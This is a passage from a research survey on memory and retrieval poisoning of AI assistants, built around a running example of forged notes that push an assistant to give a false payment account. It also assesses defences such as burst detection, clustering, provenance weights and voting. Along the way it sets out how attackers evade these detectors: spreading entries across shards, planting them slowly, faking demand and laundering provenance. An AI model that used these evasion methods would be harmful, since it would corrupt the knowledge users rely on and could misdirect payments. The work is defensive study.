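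The figure for BGE-large, the model in the main experiments, rose from 4.5 to 8.8 places because the researchers rebuilt the sentinels and thresholds for this comparison. On a collection of general web text, the attacker kept 7.8 places. The main result of 4.5 is therefore close to the best case for the defender. However, these tests used the two statistics, and the researchers report the classifier test only for BGE-large.

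A large store often divides its entries among several machines, called shards. If each shard looks for bursts only among its own new entries, an attacker can evade even the simple burst statistic by spreading the planted entries across different shards. If the store assigns entries to 100 shards at random, ten planted entries will all land on different shards about 63% of the time by chance. To detect these floods, the store must check new entries from all shards together.

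An attacker who stores one forged note a week never produces a burst, so the detector can also miss this flood unless it compares new entries with old ones. Computing the statistics takes about 10% of the time needed to index an entry, but the system has to collect a batch first. It can either delay new entries until the batch is complete or let people retrieve them before they are checked.

### Why MEMSAD's guarantee can also hold

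Gowda proves MEMSAD's detection guarantee under the assumption that the victim's question is already in the query history. The guarantee therefore doesn't contradict Pathak and Sharma's limit, which applies to defenders who have not seen the question.

If the clerk asks about Norland's account every week, that question is in the history, so MEMSAD can compare each forged note with it. If the flood targets a question nobody has asked yet, MEMSAD has the same limit as any other test that uses embeddings and a set of reference queries.

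The results also concern different quantities, since Gowda's guarantee is about recall alone and the limit is about recall minus the false-positive rate. One control in Gao and colleagues' benchmark rejects every new record. It blocks all attacks and all legitimate updates, so its recall minus its false-positive rate is zero, which is compatible with any limit. MEMSAD is far more selective, although it also rejected the finance team's genuine note in the earlier example.

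For the guarantee to hold, the question must be in the history, and the planted entry's similarity to it must exceed that of the best trusted entry by more than $\kappa\sigma$ plus an allowance for calibration error. In the Norland example, $\kappa = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.08$, so the gap has to be larger than 0.16. The forged notes have a similarity of 0.90 and the best genuine entry 0.83, a gap of only 0.07. MEMSAD may still flag the forged notes, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

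An attacker may also be able to influence the query history that MEMSAD uses for comparison. Gowda acknowledges that the guarantee fails if a colluding user manipulates this history. The history discards its oldest queries when full, so a colleague who asks enough other questions could push out the one about Norland.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises another objection to detectors of this type: an attacker can plant many similar entries until they become the norm. This affects MEMSAD only if the planted entries enter its sample of trusted entries. Suppose ten forged notes with a score of 0.68 join a sample of 50 trusted entries with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold rises from 0.56 to about 0.70, so further copies of the forged notes pass.

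### Holding entries provisionally

A system that can't check entries immediately needs a rule for whether people can retrieve them in the meantime. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the search return a new entry at once, but only until a deadline. If the entry passes its checks in time, it becomes trusted. Otherwise, the system hides it, and it can reappear only if it passes later.

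A separate timer enforces the deadline, so a backlog of unchecked entries can't delay it. With a deadline of $T_p$ after the entry first becomes visible, and a delay of $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ before the search stops returning the entry, the time $E_u$ for which an unchecked entry is visible satisfies

$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}.$$

With a one-second deadline, the delay can lengthen the exposure by over 40%, since one configuration of the database software Milvus took up to about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases.

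The test used 600 newsgroup posts with planted passages that repeated a target question and added filler. The system returned five results per query. The table shows medians over five runs with a backlog of checks and a one-second deadline.

| Policy | Times a query returned a planted passage | What happened to genuine new entries |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | Visible at once |
| Check before showing | 0 | Visible after 6.3 seconds |
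| Show at once, no deadline | 34 | Visible at once |
| Show at once, with a deadline | 7 | Visible within 3 milliseconds, then hidden for about 5 seconds |

Without a backlog, the deadline made no difference because the checks finished before it expired. A deadline of 0.15 seconds reduced the count from seven to one, and a deadline of two seconds doubled it to 14. The method doesn't weaken a planted passage while it is visible. The passages displaced one of the five results on average, which is less than a flood displaces, so this was a test of timing.

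These times suit a news service better than an assistant's memory. The clerk can wait six seconds for a new note about Norland, so checking each note before making it available would be safer. A deadline is more useful when checks are slow and new information is urgent.

The main comparison used checks that were always right. The researchers then replaced them with a real detector, which measured how similar the two halves of a passage were and how far the passage was from its ten nearest neighbours in the store. They tuned the detector to passages made by one recipe, and it caught 125 of 128 new passages made the same way. It caught only 4 of 64 when the attacker used a different recipe that added a natural-sounding ending.

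The detector also rejected 65 of 320 genuine entries (about 20%) but flagged only 6% of the attacks it wasn't tuned for. In each replay with 300 new entries, it approved 38 planted passages. All of them were still visible at the end because the deadline doesn't apply to entries that have passed their checks.

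## Detecting floods when a query is answered

A flood works only if its entries are retrieved together, so even a flood that passed every write-time check has to appear in the results when someone asks the target question. Suppose the clerk asks which account to use for Norland Paper, and the search returns five notes that all give account 4471. The system can then compare just the notes that are about to influence the answer. If it keeps the right records, it can also look up when each note arrived, who wrote it and which other questions have retrieved it.

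### Clusters that only one question retrieves

The demand for an entry or a cluster is the record of which real queries retrieve it. No write-time test can use demand, because a new entry has none yet. Pathak and Sharma found that their best write-time classifier could not distinguish a flood from some legitimate uploads, and they built a retrieval-time detector based on demand.

The detector combines two measurements. Recency is the share of a query's top-k entries that arrived within a recent window. Demand concentration measures how few distinct queries retrieve the same recent cluster. The detector flags a query if its results are mostly new and almost no other query retrieves them. This invented example shows four groups of five entries in the workplace memory:

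| Entries retrieved together | Stored in the past week | Other questions that retrieve them | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notes about Norland's account | 5 of 5 | 0 | Yes |
| New travel policy | 5 of 5 | 40 | No |
| Old rules for paying suppliers | 0 of 5 | 12 | No |
| Genuine notes about another supplier's change of bank | 5 of 5 | 0 | Yes |

Recency alone would also flag the travel policy, but many employees ask about travel. The last row is a false alarm because only the clerk asks about that supplier, so the genuine notes are in as little demand as the forged ones.

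Pathak and Sharma tested the detector on floods against 300 target queries and on 300 legitimate uploads that each covered one topic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught every flood, while the write-time classifier caught 4.2% of them. The detector flagged none of the 714 ordinary queries that retrieved new legitimate entries.

Those 714 queries average about 2.4 per upload, so the detector may have relied on the small difference between one query and two or three. The comparison with the classifier may also be uneven. The uploads that confused the classifier lay in directions with few sentinel queries, where users' queries are probably rare too. The paper doesn't say whether the 300 uploads in this test lay in such directions. If they didn't, the classifier had the harder task.

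The detector periodically checks recent retrievals. This doesn't slow down storing entries, but the alarm may come after the assistant has answered. One wrong answer could be enough for the clerk to send a payment to the wrong account.

### How an attacker can fake or avoid demand

Pathak and Sharma describe four ways around their detector but don't measure how well any of them works. One is to target a popular question, so that there is real demand for the planted entries. Popular subjects usually have more genuine entries, though, so the attacker may have to settle for only some of the places in the results. Another is to spread the planted entries over several popular questions, so that no cluster seems to serve only one question.

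An attacker can defeat the recency measurement by injecting the notes slowly, which also evades write-time checks for bursts. If the attacker adds one forged note a week, a one-week window covers only one of the five. But the early notes then appear beside the correct entries for several weeks, and the clerk may notice the contradiction.

The attacker can also create false demand for the planted entries by asking questions that retrieve them. In the shared workplace assistant, this takes a few minutes. Counting the different people who retrieve a cluster, instead of the different queries, would force the attacker to use several accounts. It would also make the clerk's legitimate questions look more suspicious, because one person asks them all.

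### Splitting the results in two

A detector can also work without any history by comparing the retrieved texts with each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses K-means clustering to split the results into two groups. The algorithm places two centres in the embedding space, assigns each text to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats the denser group as suspicious because planted texts for the same question tend to resemble each other.

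K-means produces two groups even when there is no attack, so removing the denser one every time would discard many genuine texts. TrustRAG therefore checks how similar the texts in a group are, using a cosine threshold of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25 for ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In tests without an attack, adding the ROUGE-L check raised the share of genuine texts kept from 48–53% to 67–88%, depending on the dataset and embedding model.

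In a further stage, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining texts, discards those that conflict or look manipulative, and decides which source to trust. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved texts:

| Planted texts | No defence | Clustering alone | Clustering and model's knowledge |
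|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against one planted text, which can't form a dense group by itself. The model's own knowledge compensates for most of this weakness, but the model answered 70% of these public-fact questions correctly without retrieving anything. It has no knowledge of Norland's account number to compare with the notes.

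The last row has a similar explanation. When the attacker planted all five texts, clustering removed nearly all of them, and the model answered 67% of questions correctly, close to its score without retrieval. In the workplace memory, removing all five forged notes would leave the assistant with no account number, which is safer than a false one, but the attacker would still have blocked the answer.

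The entries in these floods were also fairly similar to each other. Those in Pathak and Sharma's wider cones had a similarity of only about 0.67, so a threshold of 0.85 would probably miss them, though this comparison is approximate because similarities vary between embedding models. Zhou and colleagues tried more varied texts, and the attack succeeded in at most 9% of cases, but this test included the model's knowledge as well as clustering.

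### When planted entries are the majority

A filter of this kind can delete planted entries, but it can't bring back the genuine ones they displaced. Li and colleagues tested TrustRAG's clustering on the top ten results retrieved under their Black-Hole attack, which plants vectors at the centres of clusters. The clustering flagged 73.7% of the planted vectors when the attacker used the stored embeddings and 58.3% when the attacker used public queries.

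On their most vulnerable dataset, the attack based on stored embeddings filled an average of 7.7 of the ten places. If the filter removes 73.7% of those planted vectors, about 2.0 remain beside at most 2.3 genuine ones, so nearly half of what the model reads is still planted. The attack based on public queries filled 9.3 places. Removing 58.3% of those leaves about 3.9 planted vectors and at most 0.7 genuine ones. Li and colleagues report that only one to three genuine documents remained after filtering.

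The system could retrieve more entries to replace those it removes. This would work against five forged notes about Norland, because the next entries in the ranking are genuine. It would help less against the Black-Hole attack, which plants so many vectors that the replacements may be planted too. The filter also leaves the planted vectors in the database, so it has to catch them again at the next query.

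### Shared writers, times and sessions

An attacker can vary the wording of a flood and still leave traces in how it was stored. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, describe a detector that reads these traces before it asks a language model to judge anything. For each set of $k$ retrieved entries, it computes three numbers:

- the share of all pairs of entries that arrived within a chosen time of each other;
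- one minus the number of different writers divided by $k$;
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name.

In the example, $k = 4$. One writer stored three forged entries two seconds apart in the same session, and the fourth entry is a legitimate definition from a wiki. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time, a fraction of 0.50. The ratio of writers to entries is also 0.50, and the share of entries from one session is 0.75. A weighted formula combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags the set without reading the text.

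If the score is below the threshold, a language model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious. The detector flags the set if the highest estimate exceeds a second threshold, calibrated on a sample of clean sets. This calibration limits false alarms without assuming anything about how good the model is.

Suppose developers choose the threshold so that at most a share $\alpha$ of $N$ clean sets score above it. If a new clean set comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the $N + 1$ places in the combined ranking. It can exceed the threshold only if it takes one of the top $\alpha N + 1$ places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most

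$$\frac{\alpha N + 1}{N + 1} \le \alpha + \frac{1}{N + 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 30$, the bound is $0.05 + 1/31 \approx 0.082$. With 200 clean sets, it would fall to about 0.055. The guarantee no longer holds if the new sets differ from the sample, for instance because the company has started using its memory for a new purpose.

The bound also covers only the language model's judgement. The metadata test has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean sets exceed, so the combined detector could flag up to about 13% of clean sets. In the published abstract, Deshmukh and Das nevertheless describe the combined detector as within the bound of about 8.2%. The false-positive rate reported in the conference slides averages 9.6% across the four language models and ranges from 6.4% to 12.2%.

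Recall averaged 99% over 48 combinations of language model, embedding model and dataset. The metadata test alone also averaged 99%, so the language models added almost nothing to recall in these tests. Without the metadata test, the language models averaged 38%, and Mistral 7B detected nothing because it gave clean entries such high probabilities that the threshold rose to 1.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report 67.8% fewer calls to the language model than checking every entry with it would require. This reduction depends on the mix of test cases, which was 60 attacks and 30 clean sets for each combination. If the metadata test flags a set, the language model doesn't need to check it, but a clean set normally goes on to the model, which checks every entry. In ordinary use, where nearly all sets are clean, the reduction would fall to about 5%.

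The high recall also depends on the attack the researchers assume, in which at least two retrieved entries are planted and these share writers, arrive close together and have the same context. The detector is not designed to catch a single entry with a trigger. Recall was 73% with two planted entries and 100% with four or more. It fell to 73% when the planted entries had different writers, to 87% when they were spread over time, and to 47% when the attack evaded all three measurements.

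In the slides, an attack that evades all three measurements counts as equivalent to a single planted entry, but five notes stored from five accounts over five weeks can still fill the clerk's results. Genuine entries, such as one colleague's notes about a real change of bank, can also share all three traits. If the memory records the assistant as the writer of everything, the measurement of writers provides no information.

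### Comparing what each entry leads to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conclusions that retrieved entries support. For each entry, a language model explains how it would handle the query using that entry alone. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, and discards entries whose chains differ too much from the rest. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" and asks the agent to revise any later plan that resembles one.

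Suppose the clerk's results contain one forged note and four genuine entries that support account 2086. The chain that leads to account 4471 stands out, so the system drops the forged note. With four forged notes and one genuine entry, the same rule would drop the genuine one. Wei and colleagues state that the method assumes most of the memory is benign. But a flood needs a majority only among the retrieved entries, which it can have while making up a tiny share of the memory.

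In the paper's own tests, the method greatly reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate but had less effect on whether the whole attack succeeded. On a health-records agent running on GPT-4o-mini with one of the embedding models, the retrieval rate fell from 100% to 2%, while the rate of successful attacks on the whole task fell from 100% to 36%. In a separate test with a Llama model, increasing the number of retrieved memories from two to eight reduced the whole-task success rate from 42% to 4%. The additional genuine memories strengthened the consensus, which suggests that the method would fail if most of the additional memories were planted.

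*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports a direct test of this weakness, using 13 of its forged log entries. On a health-records task, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three language models, whether A-MemGuard used a simple rule or a language model to compare entries. On question answering and shopping tasks, where the agent also had other evidence, the simple rule reduced the success rate only from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%, respectively.

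A-MemGuard also performed poorly against an attack that wasn't designed to defeat a consensus. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary user ask an agent questions containing a short remark that presented one patient's record as another's. They planted 90 records in a memory of 5,842 genuine ones, retrieved four records for each of 103 queries and repeated this for nine pairs of patients. They then ran A-MemGuard's official code on the results.

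The detector flagged 72 to 81% of the planted records' appearances in the results (75.6% on average), but also 41 to 48% of the genuine records' appearances (44.9% on average). If it flagged genuine records at the same rate when there was no attack, and errors were independent, it would flag at least one of four genuine records for about 91% of queries.

The false-positive rate might be lower without an attack. For the two patient pairs with published counts, more than half of the retrieved records were planted, so the genuine records could have looked like the outliers. But A-MemGuard also flagged 43.4% of the appearances of genuine records during the conversational attack of Dong and colleagues, which usually placed fewer planted records in the results, so a planted majority is unlikely to explain all the false alarms.

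### How many alarms are real

These tests contained far more attacks than an ordinary memory is likely to encounter. Two thirds of the sets in the *MemShield* tests were attacks, for example. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of retrievals contain an attack, and a detector has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

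$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}.$$

Suppose an attack affects one retrieval in 1,000. Out of 100,000 retrievals, 100 contain an attack and 99,900 do not. A detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags all 100 attacks and 999 clean retrievals. Only 100 of its 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The table applies the formula to the measured rates:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
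|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-based detector | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| MemShield | 99% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| A-MemGuard in the *MAFIA* test | 75.6% | 44.9% | 0.2% |

The A-MemGuard figures are for individual entries, so its row assumes that one in 1,000 retrieved entries is planted. The real share of attacks is unknown and will differ between memories.

If the workplace assistant searched its memory 1,000 times a day, the demand-based detector would raise about eleven alarms, one of them real. A person could check that many, especially if the system grouped repeated alarms about the same entries. Deleting every flagged cluster automatically would be a poor policy because it would remove about ten genuine clusters for each planted one.

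At this rate of attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. The company could instead run the detector only on questions about payments, where an attacker has more to gain. If one in 50 of those retrievals contained an attack, about two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be real.

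## Limiting the influence of entries that escape detection

Some planted entries will get past every detector, so a memory also needs ways to limit the harm they do. Karunanidhi measured that harm with a very weak attack that consisted of plain false statements with no trigger, command or optimised wording.

### Three false statements per question

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. Each question had its own memory of about 250 exchanges. For each question, a language model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it, reusing the question's key words. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the total, and the system retrieved 15 entries per question.

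Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted entry ranked first for every question, and planted entries took 20% of the places in the results, so the search must have returned all three nearly every time. In a variant with the same planted entries, accuracy was only 0.317 even though the search still returned the genuine evidence for 99% of questions. The attack therefore didn't depend on displacing the genuine evidence, since the model usually had both versions in its context when it answered wrongly.

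The memory software, Aegis, screens each entry before storing it, but it refused none of the 360 false entries. In separate tests, its strongest configuration caught 83% of the instructions hidden in tool outputs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious-looking words. The abstract pairs the 83% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate comes from a version that lacked the final language-model check and caught only 62%.

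Better screening of the text alone would hardly help, because a sentence with a false account number looks just like one with the true number. A checker needs to get the correct number from another source, such as the bank.

### The arithmetic of a provenance weight

Aegis also uses provenance when it ranks entries. Leaving out some smaller terms, such as the entry's age, the score is

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cos(q, m) + w_t \, \tau(m),$$

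where $\tau$ is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool outputs, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7 \, w_t}{w_s}.$$

Aegis shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted entries were more similar to the question than the genuine evidence by 0.32, which exceeds that margin. Accuracy was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the result without a provenance weight.

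Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475. But only the false entries had the untrusted label in this test, so in two further tests, genuine material also had that label.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy with no provenance weight | Accuracy with $w_t = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|
| False entries labelled untrusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
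| False entries and some harmless ones labelled untrusted | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| No false entries, but the true evidence labelled untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The 0.700 overstates how well this works, because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so ranking untrusted entries lower removed distractions along with the false statements. In the last test, the search returned no true evidence for any of the 120 questions. Most of the model's responses were some form of "I don't know", which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory useless.

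The penalty can hurt genuine entries more than forged ones. With a margin of 0.544, a forged entry with a similarity of 0.90 outranks every trusted entry below about 0.36, while a genuine untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.58 outranks only those below about 0.04. This may explain why planted entries kept 8.8% of the places in the first test, while all the genuine evidence disappeared in the last one.

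Genuine evidence often arrives from outside. The workplace assistant's correct account number came from Norland's own supplier form, which a cautious system would label untrusted. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence arrives this way, the memory fails to answer about 10% of the questions it could have answered.

The paper concludes that no value of the weight works, but it tested only two. A margin slightly above 0.32 might have stopped this attack with less harm. But an attacker who optimised the wording could probably increase the similarity, and the defender would have to raise the weight again.

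### A cap on places

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted entries can take, instead of lowering their scores, but did not build or test such a cap.

Suppose the workplace assistant retrieves five entries and allows at most two untrusted ones. It would then retrieve only two of five forged notes about Norland, however similar they were to the question, and trusted entries would fill the other three places. If there were no forged notes, the supplier form could still take one of the two places open to untrusted entries.

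But forged notes and genuine outside documents would compete for the same two places. Forged notes with similarities of 0.90 would keep out the supplier form, which has a similarity of 0.83. Limiting each source to one place would prevent a single sender from taking both, but an attacker with several accounts would count as several sources.

The cap would also have to be strict, because an entry with a trigger needs only one place. Karunanidhi's false entries took only three of 15 places, so a cap of 20% would have changed nothing.

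### Choosing varied entries

A system can also limit repetition without knowing where entries came from. Maximal marginal relevance, a method Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, chooses the results one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already chosen. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, the next entry is the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cos(q, m) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{m' \in S} \cos(m, m').$$

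A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the ordinary ranking, and lower values favour variety. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) uses $\lambda = 0.75$ to choose ten texts from the 40 most similar.

Suppose a forged note with a similarity of 0.90 has taken first place in the clerk's results. With $\lambda = 0.7$, three candidates for second place might score as follows:

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the first note | Score |
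|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the first note | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.333 |
| Forged note from a wider cone | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.387 |
| Genuine account details | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.356 |

The genuine entry beats the near-copy but loses to the more varied forgery.

A simplified model shows why changing $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. Suppose entries resemble each other only because they all resemble the question, as in a cone centred on it. Two entries with similarities $a$ and $b$ to the question then have a similarity of about $ab$ to each other. If $a$ is the highest similarity among the entries already chosen, a candidate with similarity $b$ scores

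$$\lambda b - (1 - \lambda)ab = b\,\big(\lambda - (1 - \lambda)a\big).$$

When $\lambda$ is at least 0.5, the bracket is positive, so the candidates keep their ordinary order and the cone keeps all its places. When $\lambda$ is low enough to make the bracket negative, the rule gives the highest scores to the entries least related to the question, such as the plans for the summer party.

The width of the cone makes no difference in this model. The rule works against entries that resemble each other more than their shared link to the question explains, as copies of one text often do. Genuine entries can have this extra resemblance too. For example, the finance team's note repeats the account number from the supplier form, so the rule might drop the confirmation.

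*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with $\lambda = 0.7$ against five planted documents per query, each containing the whole query. At least one planted document stayed in the top ten for 100% of queries on one collection and 91% on the other, the same as without the method. This measure could hardly have improved, because the method always chooses the most relevant candidate first. The measure also doesn't show whether the number of planted documents in the top ten fell. On the first collection, a standard measure of ranking quality rose from 0.183 to 0.234, compared with 0.465 before the attack, so the method probably displaced or demoted some planted documents. On the second, ranking quality barely changed.

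Favoring variety can make retrieval worse even without an attack. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that maximal marginal relevance consistently lowered ranking quality in collections devoted to one field. Many workplace memories resemble such collections.

Attackers can also vary the passages they plant. In *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model gave each planted passage a different style and a different argument for the same false answer. One passage also cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The attack's average success rate against TrustRAG, the clustering defence described earlier, was 29%, compared with 2% for PoisonedRAG's passages.

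### Voting across entries

RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) has the language model answer separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers, for example by counting which keywords recur. A single persuasive passage can't influence how the model reads the others, and the method offers a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of planted passages.

The guarantee requires the planted passages to be a minority. Pathak and Sharma point out that their cone attack breaks this condition by taking all ten places.

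Even a minority of forged entries can spoil a simple vote, because entries that don't mention the answer aren't counted. Two forged notes among the clerk's five results would tie with the two entries that give the correct account number. Voting also works better for questions with a single answer than for those that combine several memories. If each of a traveller's five requirements is in a different entry, no requirement gets more than one vote.

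Chen and colleagues tested RobustRAG under conditions its guarantee doesn't cover, with five planted passages and five retrieved ones. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, their attack succeeded in 61 to 76% of cases, depending on the language model, compared with 90 to 92% without a defence. A later method, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), looks for a set of passages that don't contradict each other and gives more weight to those ranked higher. Planted passages that all support one false answer also form such a set. ReliabilityRAG generally did better than RobustRAG in its own poisoning tests, particularly when the attacked passage ranked low, but in Chen and colleagues' test the attack succeeded against it in 91 to 93% of cases.

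### Laundered provenance

Provenance weights and caps both assume that the labels are right. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to "launder" an untrusted entry:

- The assistant summarises a forged letter, and the store records the assistant as the author.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text, for example when the supplier database returns a comment copied from an email.
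- The attacker plants several entries that appear to confirm each other.

Louck tested agents running on eight models, with tasks such as making payments and sending data. Without a defence, laundered entries led to the attacker's action in 68% of runs. The rate was still 68% with a defence that scored how trustworthy the content seemed, but fell to 47% with one that tracked which entries came from which sources.

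These figures partly follow from the rules Louck programmed. The trust-scoring rule accepts any value stated in two entries, and the source-tracking rule accepts an entry once laundering has removed its link to the source. The results show a gap in such rules, but not how often it would matter in real products.

Louck's alternative uses a separate monitor that labels each entry by the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the assistant rewrites it. The assistant can use an untrusted value for a payment or similar action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves that exact action. Before paying account 4471, the assistant would need confirmation from, say, the supplier register and the bank, or the user's approval of that payment.

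This rule blocked every laundering attempt, and the agents still carried out every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. In a separate test, the labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept its own record of them.

The rule restricts only actions, so the assistant could still tell the clerk that the account is 4471, and the clerk could make the payment by hand. The rule also fails if the attacker controls enough trusted sources. With two independent sources compromised, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs. Requiring three confirmations stopped the attack again, but would mean asking the user more often.

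Carrying labels through summaries also marks more genuine memories as untrusted, including the assistant's own summary of Norland's supplier form. Karunanidhi's heavier ranking weight could then push these memories out of the results. Louck's rule avoids this by leaving them available and limiting only what the agent can do with them.

### Trust scores from a language model

A system could instead ask a language model how far to trust each entry. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried this with a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. As in the conversational attack of Dong and colleagues, the attack used instructions to swap patients' records.

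With Gemini 2.0 Flash as both agent and judge, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries and gave each the full score of 1.0. Of these 82, 54 were attacks. A second filter was meant to remove low-scoring entries at retrieval, but it would have kept all 54. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty.

Both are older models, and newer ones may judge such instructions better. But the scoring also had the dataset's correct answers to check against, which a real memory would lack.

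### Finding the cause afterwards

If a planted entry causes harm, an investigator can look for it by removing entries and rerunning the task. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three agents that shared a memory and wrote business or medical reports. A planted document, written like a company policy, led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they were supposed to leave out.

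The method repeats the task several times to confirm the harm, then removes the most frequently retrieved entry and repeats the task. If the harm continues, it restores that entry and removes the next one. It identifies the cause as the first entry whose removal stops the harm. This doesn't require reading the suspect text, which helps when the text looks like an ordinary policy.

The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks, or 87.5%. This count excludes a twenty-fifth attack because the harm didn't recur when the task was repeated. Including it lowers the rate to 84%. In the three failures, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone, apparently because earlier reports in the memory were full of clinical terms. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 20%.

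Without such a test, developers may blame the wrong part of the system. In 64 cases where the planted document had caused the harm, one existing log-analysis method attributed every failure to the model, and retraining the model would not have removed the document from the memory.

Removing one entry at a time works poorly against a flood. If the investigator removes one of five forged notes about Norland, the other four can still produce the false answer. Testing every set of five in a memory of 100 entries would take about 75 million tests, compared with 100 for single entries. Ahad and colleagues suggest a guided search over combinations. For the false account number, an investigator could instead remove every entry that mentions 4471 and ask the question again.

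The search can begin only after someone has noticed the harm. It identifies the entry that caused the harm but does not show whether an attacker wrote it, since an honest but outdated note about Norland's old account would produce the same result as a forged one. Deleting the entry may not be enough, because the assistant may have saved its own summary of it. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that summaries can lose the label showing that their content came from outside. An investigator who deletes a forged letter therefore also needs a record of every entry the assistant derived from it.
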